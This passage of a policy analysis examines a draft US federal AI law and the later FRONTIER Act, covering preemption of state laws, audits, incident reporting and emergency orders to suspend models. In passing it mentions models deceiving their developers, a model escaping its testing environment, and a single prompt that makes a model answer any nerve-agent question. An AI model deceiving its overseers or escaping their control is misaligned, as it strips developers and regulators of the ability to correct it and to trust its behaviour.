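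He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, but California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that arrived at a slaughterhouse unable to walk. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, but the issue was whether they could walk.) The justices unanimously held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. If it were valid, they reasoned, any state could control slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow its rules.

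Bullock concludes that the bar would probably cover any law that a company can realistically obey only by changing how it develops a model, even if the law is written as a rule about deployment.

The case supports his argument less than it first appears to. He concedes that the meat statute used broader language than the draft. The statute also did not expressly protect state rules on sales, whereas section 121 protects rules on "offering, or use". The justices also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, because those bans keep a whole product off the market without regulating how a slaughterhouse does its work. By the same logic, a state could perhaps ban companion chatbots for children altogether but not require developers to train safer ones, which would favour crude laws over careful ones.

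Chilson objects that Bullock keeps writing about laws on "AI development" when the draft covers only the development of AI models. A model is the underlying component that an AI product runs on. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, while hundreds of thousands or even millions of AI systems appear every year, many of them built on someone else's model. In state laws, "developers" usually refers to the people who build those systems, and the draft would treat much of their work as deployment.

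This is a good answer on much of TRAIGA. A company that wraps another firm's model in an app for producing illegal deepfakes has developed a system but not a model, so Texas could still punish it. Chilson adds that Texas cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. But if someone trained a model for the same purpose and then released it, Texas would be punishing them at least partly for what they did before deployment. A court might hold that TRAIGA applies to the app maker but not to the person who trained the model. General criminal law would still cover anyone who made or shared the illegal images.

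His claim that the bar is narrow also depends on how few companies train cutting-edge models, but the bar also covers Ginkgo and the bank with the ten-weight model. Section 121 counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as a developer, and a student can fine-tune a small one in an afternoon. Many of the vendors that Colorado regulates presumably train their own scoring models. Colorado might still be able to enforce duties that arise when a vendor sells its tool, but probably not duties about how the vendor trained it.

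The sponsors' reading is also broader than his. A company can use separate software to add a watermark to a picture after the model has produced it, so a law requiring watermarks does not obviously regulate the development of a model. If Trahan's office thinks the bar covers part of SB 942, it must be reading "specifically regulating" fairly broadly. A judge would give much more weight to the statute's text than to a list of frequently asked questions, but companies would certainly quote the list.

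### A chatbot law that only retraining can satisfy

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a state forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot if the underlying model, tested without filters or special instructions, encourages self-harm in more than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. Dogwood's model does so in 1 in 200. Adding filters wouldn't help it pass, so Dogwood would have to retrain the model to keep offering it to minors.

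On Bullock's reading, the bar would displace this law. The law works as an order to change the model's training, although the state claims to regulate what Dogwood offers to minors. California's sales ban worked in much the same way, as an order to slaughterhouses.

Chilson's missing word makes no difference here, because the law is plainly about the model. He would have to argue that the law does not "specifically" regulate development, or that the exception for "offering" a product protects the law. He raises the first argument but says only that the answer is "not obvious". Bullock probably has the stronger argument, because a test that removes everything except the model leaves a company with only the model to change.

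If the state instead tests the finished product, with its filters and instructions in place, Dogwood could comply by adding a better filter. A company that rents Dogwood's model and cannot retrain it could do the same. This law should survive even under Bullock's reading, because companies can obey it without changing the model.

Idaho's actual law resembles this second version. Chilson says it requires chatbot operators to provide disclosures, a protocol for users who mention suicide, safety measures for minors, and account and privacy tools. None of that requires retraining. The law also protects a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot service breaks the rules. DLA Piper's lawyers also expect laws on companion bots to be unaffected. Bullock seems too pessimistic about Idaho's law.

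Opponents of the draft go further than he does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argues that developers can obey rules against chatbots encouraging suicide only by training their models differently. This is too strong, since a filter can catch a dangerous answer before the user sees it. But the argument has some basis, as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that AI companies' own safety frameworks treat filters as a thin last line of defence.

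Suppose a third law required that a chatbot almost never encourage self-harm, and the best filters missed 1 bad answer in 50. A company might then need both a filter and retraining. If better filters came out the next year, it could comply without retraining. The state's ability to enforce its law would depend on how good filters were that year, which is a poor way to divide power between governments.

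### Would states dare to enforce the laws they kept?

The uncertainty could matter even if the states eventually won in court. Demand Progress predicts that companies would challenge nearly every state AI law as a regulation of development, and that an attorney general with a small budget would hesitate to spend years fighting them.

One of its examples is California's AB 1064, a bill to keep children away from chatbots that posed certain risks. Critics of the bill said that complying with it would force companies to change how they train and evaluate their models. If the draft became law, a company could easily make the same argument in a lawsuit.

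Colorado's experience is better evidence. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the state's AI law. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, as Andy Jung recounts for the Washington Legal Foundation. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one, SB 189, without having lost at trial. Section 121 would have given xAI another argument.

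Congress could reduce this problem by telling courts how to decide doubtful cases. Jung quotes Anthropic's view that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". The sponsors would need to write that into the statute, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that judges should not presume in the states' favour when Congress has written an express preemption clause. They could also add examples of what states may do. If the draft confirmed that states may set safety standards for finished chatbots, Idaho would not have to defend its law in court to settle that question.

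### What would happen after three years?

The bar would expire three years after enactment, on the same day as the duties to publish, report incidents and undergo audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions only the bar's expiry in its answers to common questions.

When the bar expired, states could probably enforce their suspended laws again without another vote, since preemption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it. If Congress enacted the draft in December 2026, California could presumably resume enforcing SB 53 in December 2029.

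New laws would take longer. States could not "establish" any while the bar was in force, and a cautious legislature might not risk passing one early with a delayed start date. The Texas legislature, which holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, would then have to wait until January 2031 unless the governor called a special session, so the three-year bar could in effect last four years there.

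The bar could also last much longer. Sections 111, 112 and 121 each have their own expiry clause, so a future Congress could renew the bar and let the duties lapse. Bullock worries instead that Congress will keep a 2026 framework indefinitely because federal laws are so hard to pass, even though better models need stronger rules. The expiry date makes that less likely, but only if Congress does not extend everything unchanged at the last minute.

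### If a court struck down half of the exchange

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A developer could argue that section 111 compels speech by requiring developers to publish their views on how their own products might cause a catastrophe.

In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from NetChoice, a technology trade group. California had required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about the harm they might do.

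Judges are more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, so the duty to publish a model's release date and languages is probably safe from legal challenge. Incident reports also look fairly safe, since companies in many industries have to tell regulators about accidents. The requirements for safety frameworks and published risk assessments are much more vulnerable.

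The draft does not specify whether the rest of it should survive if a court struck down the framework requirements, but courts normally presume that it should. In that case, the audits would continue, but auditors would be checking companies against frameworks that the law no longer required them to write. States would still be barred from enforcing their own laws on frameworks.

This would give a developer a good reason to sue, since it could get rid of a federal duty and keep its protection from state law. Critics suggest an inseverability clause, under which striking down the duties would also end that protection, so developers would have more to lose by suing.

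The clause would need limits so that a judge's objection to one minor item in a transparency report would not dissolve the entire regime. Congress would also have to decide what happens if a court excuses only the company that sued. The simplest version would end the bar for any developer that a court ruling excused from publishing a framework or hiring an auditor.

States might challenge the other half of the exchange, Section 121's bar on state laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws. Valid preemption has to regulate private parties or give them rights. Section 121 reads like an order to the states, but so does the 1978 law that stops them from regulating airline fares. The Court approved of that law in *Murphy* because in substance it gives airlines a right to be free of state rules. The bar would probably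 survive for the same reason. If it were struck down, the duties on developers would presumably remain and the states would have given up nothing.

### Who rejected the exchange, and why

Many opponents wanted a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, but thought the draft would create a ceiling instead. Before the draft came out, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, had signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, arguing that "federal legislation should be a floor, not a ceiling" because a fixed framework would soon be obsolete.

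The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the flight attendants' union answered the draft with a "Hard no" and called it a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies at workers' expense. AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* describes their statement as echoing the AFL-CIO's.

Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* reports on a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers, from both parties and 42 states, objected to losing their powers. They feared the draft could override laws on discrimination, consumer privacy, and models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material. They also expected technology companies to use the preemption to challenge laws that the sponsors never meant to displace.

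More than 130 groups signed the letter Demand Progress organized, according to *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (Demand Progress, 2026). They liked some of the draft, including the rules for auditors and enforcement by state attorneys general, but thought Congress should pass those parts without preempting state laws. They also denied that companies face a patchwork of conflicting state laws.

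Their last point holds for the frontier safety laws, which are close copies of one another. But a floor would not give companies the single standard the sponsors promised, because every state could add to it. Passing only the good parts would also have required Obernolte to agree to them without preemption, and he had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption.

The ACLU said the draft could block anything from privacy rules to antidiscrimination requirements and AI safety laws, but it overlooked the exception for general laws. An ordinary civil rights statute would still apply to an AI company, though a state could not require tests for bias during training. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more narrowly that the evidence of discrimination is often in training records that only the developer has. Plaintiffs could still demand those records in a lawsuit, but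 the state could not require the developer to create them.

Some Democrats thought the draft did too little. On the day it came out, three leaders of the party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The statement doesn't identify what was missing. Ted Lieu, one of the three, later said there were "a lot of issues it does not cover", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

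Bullock finds the commission's criticism misguided and asks which other bill does meet the moment. That is a fair question about the draft's duties. Lieu's complaint is stronger when applied to its bar on state regulation, because states could no longer regulate developers on issues the draft ignores.

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) called the proposed federal regime "weak and convoluted". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, another consumer group, told the Washington Examiner that the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter".

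NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort, Roll Call reported, but thought the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. It wanted to keep the preemption and soften the duties on developers, while most critics wanted the reverse.

Anthropic preferred narrow preemption, even though a broad bar on state laws would benefit the company. This was a general position rather than an assessment of the draft.

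Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, offered the best test of fairness when he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft comes close to passing for catastrophic risks at large developers, because its incident reports and audits would cover important things that no state's reports or audits do. It fails for smaller developers and for every other kind of harm, because it would remove state powers over development and replace them with almost nothing.

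### Net-negative as written

Bullock reached a similar verdict. He considers the draft by far the best federal framework for frontier safety publicly introduced so far, but "net-negative" if Congress enacted it unchanged. He is more concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about losing existing ones. As models become more dangerous and the risks harder to deny, he expects states to adopt measures that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

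California, New York and Illinois all passed their first frontier safety laws within about a year, while Congress passed none, so it is reasonable to expect more from the states than from Congress. Future state laws are easy to overlook when judging the exchange because nobody can say what they would contain.

He also thinks the bargain is bad politics, because parents' groups and others who want child-safety rules for developers would lose those rules in exchange for protections against bioweapons and runaway models, and these groups have enough influence to defeat a bill. He would accept an exchange in which Congress displaced only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced them with federal ones. He predicts that if the sponsors made that clear in the text, an overwhelming majority of AI safety advocates would support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

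### The Fable 5 order

Bullock also warns against simply rejecting the draft, citing mainly the order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on June 12. Under export-control rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A company with millions of users cannot easily check everyone's citizenship, so barring foreign nationals meant ending public access.

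He criticizes the government for apparently being caught by surprise and having to improvise, but takes no position on whether the vulnerability behind the order was serious enough to justify it. Without a new statute, he expects officials and intelligence agencies to keep handling dangerous models case by case, in an increasingly secretive and military style. He thinks doing nothing is no longer defensible. Chilson, who disagrees with him on much else, also criticizes the White House for blocking models unpredictably and wants Congress to take charge.

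The warning is a persuasive argument for some federal law, but less so for this draft. Incident reports and audits might have made the government less surprised, but it could have issued the same order even if the draft had been law, because the draft doesn't limit the use of export controls or give a company the right to a hearing before officials pull its model.

The bar might even make improvised orders more likely. Suppose a new danger that the federal duties did not cover appeared in 2028. States could not respond by regulating how companies develop their models, and Congress might take years to act. The quickest remaining option would be another emergency order from the executive branch.

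## How did the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, change the duties?

Obernolte, Trahan and their four co-sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft's rules for frontier developers. On July 23 they introduced the revised rules as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill still offers companies a national standard in exchange for new duties, but it takes much less authority away from the states. It would also let the government order a developer to stop using a dangerous model.

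The right-hand column below follows the text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | The draft (June) | The FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier | 10^26 operations and over $50 million in revenue last year | 10^26 operations, no revenue floor |
| Higher tiers | Large: over $500 million in revenue last year | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
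| Changing the thresholds | Congress only | Commerce may raise them; only Congress may lower them |
| Reportable incidents | Unauthorized access to weights, failed safeguards, loss of control | Unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
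| Outside review | Licensed auditor every six months for large developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed assessor, reporting at least every six months, for very large ones |
| Risks of internal use | A reporting channel that nobody has to use | Summary every three months from large developers |
| Ownership filings | None | Yearly for large developers |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
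| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Regulator | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with no money authorized |
| State laws barred | Those specifically regulating AI model development | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Expiry | Three years, except for whistleblower protection | None |

### Three tiers instead of two

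Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, even if it earns nothing. This definition answers the main objection to the draft's thresholds. Birch, the invented lab with $3 billion from investors and no sales, would have to report a theft of its weights, and would have to produce a transparency report if it ever released a model.

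The upper tiers depend on what a company and its affiliates have earned and spent over the previous 36 months. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it, so a lab could not stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. Probably about five companies would count as very large. A company's status could change on the first day of any month. A newly large developer would have 90 days to write a framework, though no developer would need one in the first year after enactment.

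A company enters the upper tiers only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. Birch could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier if it had almost no revenue, so it wouldn't have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. The sponsors should let spending alone put a company in the upper tiers, because a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford a safety plan.

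The spending test also reduces the duties of some profitable companies. Hazel, another invented company, is a retailer that earns $3 billion a year and has spent $400 million on AI in three years, more than enough to train a model above the threshold. Hazel would have needed a framework and a licensed auditor under the draft, but it would be in the lowest tier under the bill. Dogwood, with $2 billion in revenue last year, would no longer need a licensed auditor either, unless it had earned more than $5 billion and spent $10 billion over the three years. Cedar, with $200 million in revenue, would move up a tier if it had spent $1 billion.

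Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, defends this design in the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying it focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is true of the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue floor, so it would include a university that trained a large enough model. The sponsors did not copy New York's exemption for academic research.

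### A threshold that can only rise

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the regime, could issue regulations to raise the figures for computing, revenue and spending, but not to lower them.

This is hard to reconcile with the instructions for using the power. The Under Secretary must choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must take account of more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold. Alder, the invented company below the threshold, trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a fifth, Alder's next model could use the same number of operations and match one that Dogwood trained with 3 × 10^26, yet Alder would still have no duties.

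Companies have reason to worry that an official could extend the law to startups without a vote in Congress. The sponsors could address this by barring the Under Secretary from lowering the threshold below a fixed limit, such as 10^25.

### Frameworks and internal use

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, whereas the June draft only allowed the Under Secretary to set them. Developers would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they published with redactions, which should discourage them from hiding scores that are merely embarrassing.

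The FRONTIER Act leaves some of the draft's gaps open. Its list of what a framework must cover omits applying safeguards, a company could weaken its framework before telling anyone, and the ban on false statements covers only transparency reports.

The sponsors also removed the draft's requirement that a framework explain how the company manages the risks of using its own models internally. The bill's list of what a framework must cover mentions internal use only as a decision the company makes after testing a model. Large developers would instead send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of their assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The government would get more current information, but the public would know less than under the draft.

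A new provision in the FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay publishing its transparency report until a wider release if, for security reasons, it first gives the model to selected customers under confidentiality obligations. Companies now release their most worrying models this way. The developer would still have to give the Under Secretary the report by the day those customers get the model.

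### Incident reports in three days

Under the FRONTIER Act, Fir, the invented company whose weights an intruder copied at noon on March 1, would have to report the theft by noon on March 4 instead of by March 16. The 72-hour deadline starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed it.

The new trigger for a model that deceives its own developer copies the one in the state laws, including the requirement that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. At least at first, the developer itself would decide whether the increase is material, so one that wanted to keep quiet could call almost any single episode immaterial.

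The sponsors removed the draft's overbroad requirement to report failed safeguards, rather than limiting it to serious failures. Suppose a researcher finds one prompt that makes Dogwood's model answer any question about nerve agents. Dogwood would not have to report this, because nobody has accessed the weights or been hurt, and the model has not escaped or deceived anyone. States could not require a report either, because the bill's ban on state incident-reporting requirements expressly covers a "material failure of a safety mitigation".

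The FRONTIER Act also changed the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with cyber weapons. But the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, as in the state laws, so a developer could ignore the danger of many small scams.

Erin Houchin, another sponsor, said that a model's escape from its developer's testing environment that week was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, such incidents would still mostly be kept from the public, because the draft's rules on confidential reports and anonymized summaries for Congress are almost unchanged. As in the draft, it is unclear whether the Under Secretary would receive the most urgent reports, which go to law enforcement.

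### An audit for large developers, an assessment for the largest

The FRONTIER Act assigns different reviewers to the draft's compliance audit and to its assessment of whether a company's safeguards are good enough.

Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, starting within a year of enactment. The auditor would need experience with experts in frontier safety but not a licence. The rules on the auditor's financial independence and on publishing the results closely follow Illinois's law. As under that law, a company with a vague framework could pass the audit, though the required minimum for frameworks should make this less likely.

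Very large developers would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The IVO could report more often than every six months if the risks justified it. Its report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate the wording of a finished draft before the government saw it. The public would get a redacted version, and the Under Secretary could review redactions that seemed excessive.

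The licensing rules would give IVOs a reason to be strict and to put their doubts in writing. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises this design because it lets verifiers improve their methods while holding them to one standard. However, the rule may be too strict to use, because if only three IVOs existed, revoking one licence would remove a third of the verifiers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the industry.

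The bill still doesn't require a developer to fix what the IVO criticizes. A developer could say in its written response that it plans to do nothing and accept an unfavourable opinion from the IVO. If the danger were imminent, the IVO would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The government would have very few options between an unfavourable opinion and a suspension. Fathom rightly wants it to have more tools for making companies close gaps early. Letting the regulator order specific fixes would also help.

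The FRONTIER Act extends the penalties to cover refusing an extra assessment, which the June draft seems to have left out by accident. But the Act contains a similar error. Its list of provisions that carry a fine includes the one that lets state attorneys general opt in, which a developer cannot violate, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep records.

### A register of developers and their owners

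Starting a year after enactment, the FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they had filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement would have to name the developer's owners under the same rules as in New York and Illinois. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, which is ten times the fine in those states but adds up to only $3.65 million a year.

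The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The bill is unclear on whether the list must include their owners. Registration begins at the large tier, so the list would omit Birch and the other labs that outsiders know least about.

### Orders to stop using a model

The most important addition, Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model, certain uses or certain groups of people, and could allow the model to keep running if the developer added particular safeguards.

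The procedure has two stages. Suppose the Secretary decides on March 1 that Dogwood's newest model is about to help someone shut down a power grid.

- On March 1 the Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Dogwood must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
- By March 11 Dogwood may apply for a hearing.
- By April 10, if Dogwood applied on the last possible day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide. Dogwood gets to see the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
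- On April 15 the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order requires a written finding with reasons.
- On July 14 a final order issued on April 15 lapses. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

The Secretary would have to lift an order as soon as the danger had passed and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, to stop a developer from getting around the order by altering the model slightly.

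These are real protections for developers, but the hearing is a weak one because the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to uphold it. No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court could ever review whether the evidence had justified it. Elm, the invented developer with revenue of $137 million a day, would lose about $6.2 billion in revenue if everything it sells were suspended for 45 days. Judges can handle emergencies within days, so the sponsors could let a court review a provisional order after two weeks without making the power much less useful.

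Challenges to final orders would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set aside an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" may be broader than the sponsors intended. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself defined as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition is met as soon as such a risk exists, even if the harm might be years away. A Secretary could argue that any model with inadequate safeguards against bioweapons qualifies. Dogwood would answer that this reading leaves the word "imminent" with no meaning. It would be safer to define the term by how soon the harm could happen.

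Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This limit looks like a response to the export-control order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. The Secretary could still bar foreign nationals from a model, but would have to give reasons and a hearing, and renew the order every few months. Officials could try to avoid Section 8 by stating a different ground, such as protecting an American technological lead. A court would then have to decide whether the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their reason.

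An order cannot recall weights that a developer has already published. It binds the developer and anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but not a stranger in another country who has already downloaded the weights. The bill has no waiting period before the release of weights, so the Secretary would have to learn of the danger before the release to prevent it. Only IVOs would have a duty to warn the Secretary, and only very large developers would have an IVO. For other developers, the Secretary would depend on incident reports to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on and no power to demand more information.

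### What the sponsors left out

The FRONTIER Act omits the draft's whistleblower section. Anyone could report an incident through the confidential channel, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from being fired. The channel covers only incidents, so it would not be the right place to report that a company had broken its own framework. The sponsors may have left whistleblower protection to Senator Grassley's bill, which offers better protection, but Congress could pass one bill without the other.

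The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, but the FRONTIER Act authorizes no funding and never mentions CAISI. Registration fees could pay only for the register. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would then have to license assessors and review reports from the most technically advanced companies in the country. The president appoints most under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, but the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this one directly, so a Secretary who disliked the law could choose someone who shared that view.

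On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill appears to be H.R. 9363. Splitting the package makes political sense, since a research office is much easier to support than a ban on state laws. If only the CAISI bill passed, the government would have experts with no power to compel anything. The FRONTIER Act alone would create a regulator without guaranteed experts or money. If both passed, Commerce would have to decide how the two offices should share staff and information.

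Nothing in the FRONTIER Act expires. This is a large reversal, because Trahan had defended the draft's three-year limit as a way to make Congress review the law. The advantages are that companies could not wait for the duties to lapse, and specialists could take a government job without expecting it to disappear. But the states would lose their powers permanently, so a mistake in the text would matter more. The bill also still lacks a clause to end the bar on state laws if a court struck down the federal duties.

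### A narrower bar on state laws

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. They could also protect minors, even with rules that affect training. A state could bar companies from offering children a chatbot whose underlying model encourages self-harm, even if retraining were the only way to comply. The draft would probably have displaced such a law. California's laws on training data and watermarks should survive, since neither is about catastrophic risk. A state could again require Ginkgo to test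 its tenant-scoring model for racial bias.

The change matters even for catastrophic risk. The bar does not seem to reach a law that required developers to build a kill switch, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have, because such a law is not about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Companies would point out that the exception for laws on the use of AI excludes any that impose duties on how developers train or release a model, but a limit on the exception does not widen the bar. SB 53's whistleblower protections also look safe, which slightly reduces the harm from leaving whistleblowers out of the federal bill.

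California could argue that SB 53 imposes no "new" obligations because it took effect in January 2026, before Congress acted. The sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target, but a judge would start with the bill's text. If the sponsors mean to displace existing laws, they should delete "new" from the bill.

In other places the bar on state rules is too wide. Two of the three areas concern only catastrophic risks, but the part on incident reporting begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without that limit or a minimum model size. Suppose a small company trains a model that routes ambulances, and a state wants the company to report every time an ambulance goes to the wrong address. The text seems to forbid this, and the federal duty would not apply because the model is far below the computing threshold, so the company would not have to report these errors to anyone.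 The state could require reports from the ambulance service, but the company may be the only one that can see the pattern.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), probably has this kind of drafting problem in mind in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He warns that courts may apply the bar to laws on the safety of patients and consumers. Repeating the words "catastrophic risk" in one clause would fix the problem.

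### How long would the gap last?

Carson's other main objection is that the bar on state laws would begin immediately, while the market for assessors "will take years to set up". He is right about the delay. A very large developer would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. If Congress enacted the bill on January 1, 2027 and the first licence came a year later, the developer could wait until January 1, 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might arrive that July. If no IVO ever got a licence, the assessments would never begin.

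But no state requires this kind of assessment, so the states would not lose one. On that timetable, yearly compliance audits would start by January 1, 2028, the same day as the first ones in Illinois. The gap is in frameworks and incident reports. California can already sue a large developer for breaking its published framework. It would probably lose that power on the day of enactment, while the federal duty to have a framework might not begin for a year. The federal channel for incident reports might not open for six months.

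The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. This is a sensible solution, and it would add little burden for companies because they already have to comply with California's law.

### Who supports the bill?

The revision won over several people who had disliked the draft. Bullock, who had called the draft net-negative, now calls the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. His main worry had been that the draft would block laws states would otherwise pass in the next three years, and the bill preserves most of the states' power to pass them. He still sees flaws in the bill and expects passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift".

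Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the draft because its bar on state laws was too broad. It now backs the bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, considers the bill meaningfully better than the draft but says important issues remain. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, likes the bill because it leaves most of the industry alone.

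Sponsors collect praise for their press releases, so the releases are poor evidence of how opinion divides. Carson's statement is more mixed. He credits the sponsors with addressing some critical concerns and giving the government a way to halt deployment, but he objects that AI companies would still decide whether a risky model's benefits justify releasing it. That is only partly true for very large developers, because an IVO would apply the same test to them, though it could not veto a release. Other developers would have no IVO.

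The developers' views are harder to establish. Trahan's office says "industry stakeholders" endorsed the bill, but the supporters it quoted in July were advocates, researchers and policy groups, with no frontier developers among them.

### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

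On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led ten members from both parties in a letter asking House leaders to act on AI legislation immediately. They described recent incidents as "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte signed the letter, as did Ted Lieu, who had rejected the June draft. They asked leaders to take up bills that committees had already approved and to advance others that were ready for committees to consider. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills committees had approved had reached the House floor.

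The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. The sponsors could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but the committees would have to start over.

### Anthropic's alternative

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

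Critics compared this proposal with the FRONTIER Act, the main frontier safety bill before Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the proposal "much weaker than" the Obernolte–Trahan bill and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today.

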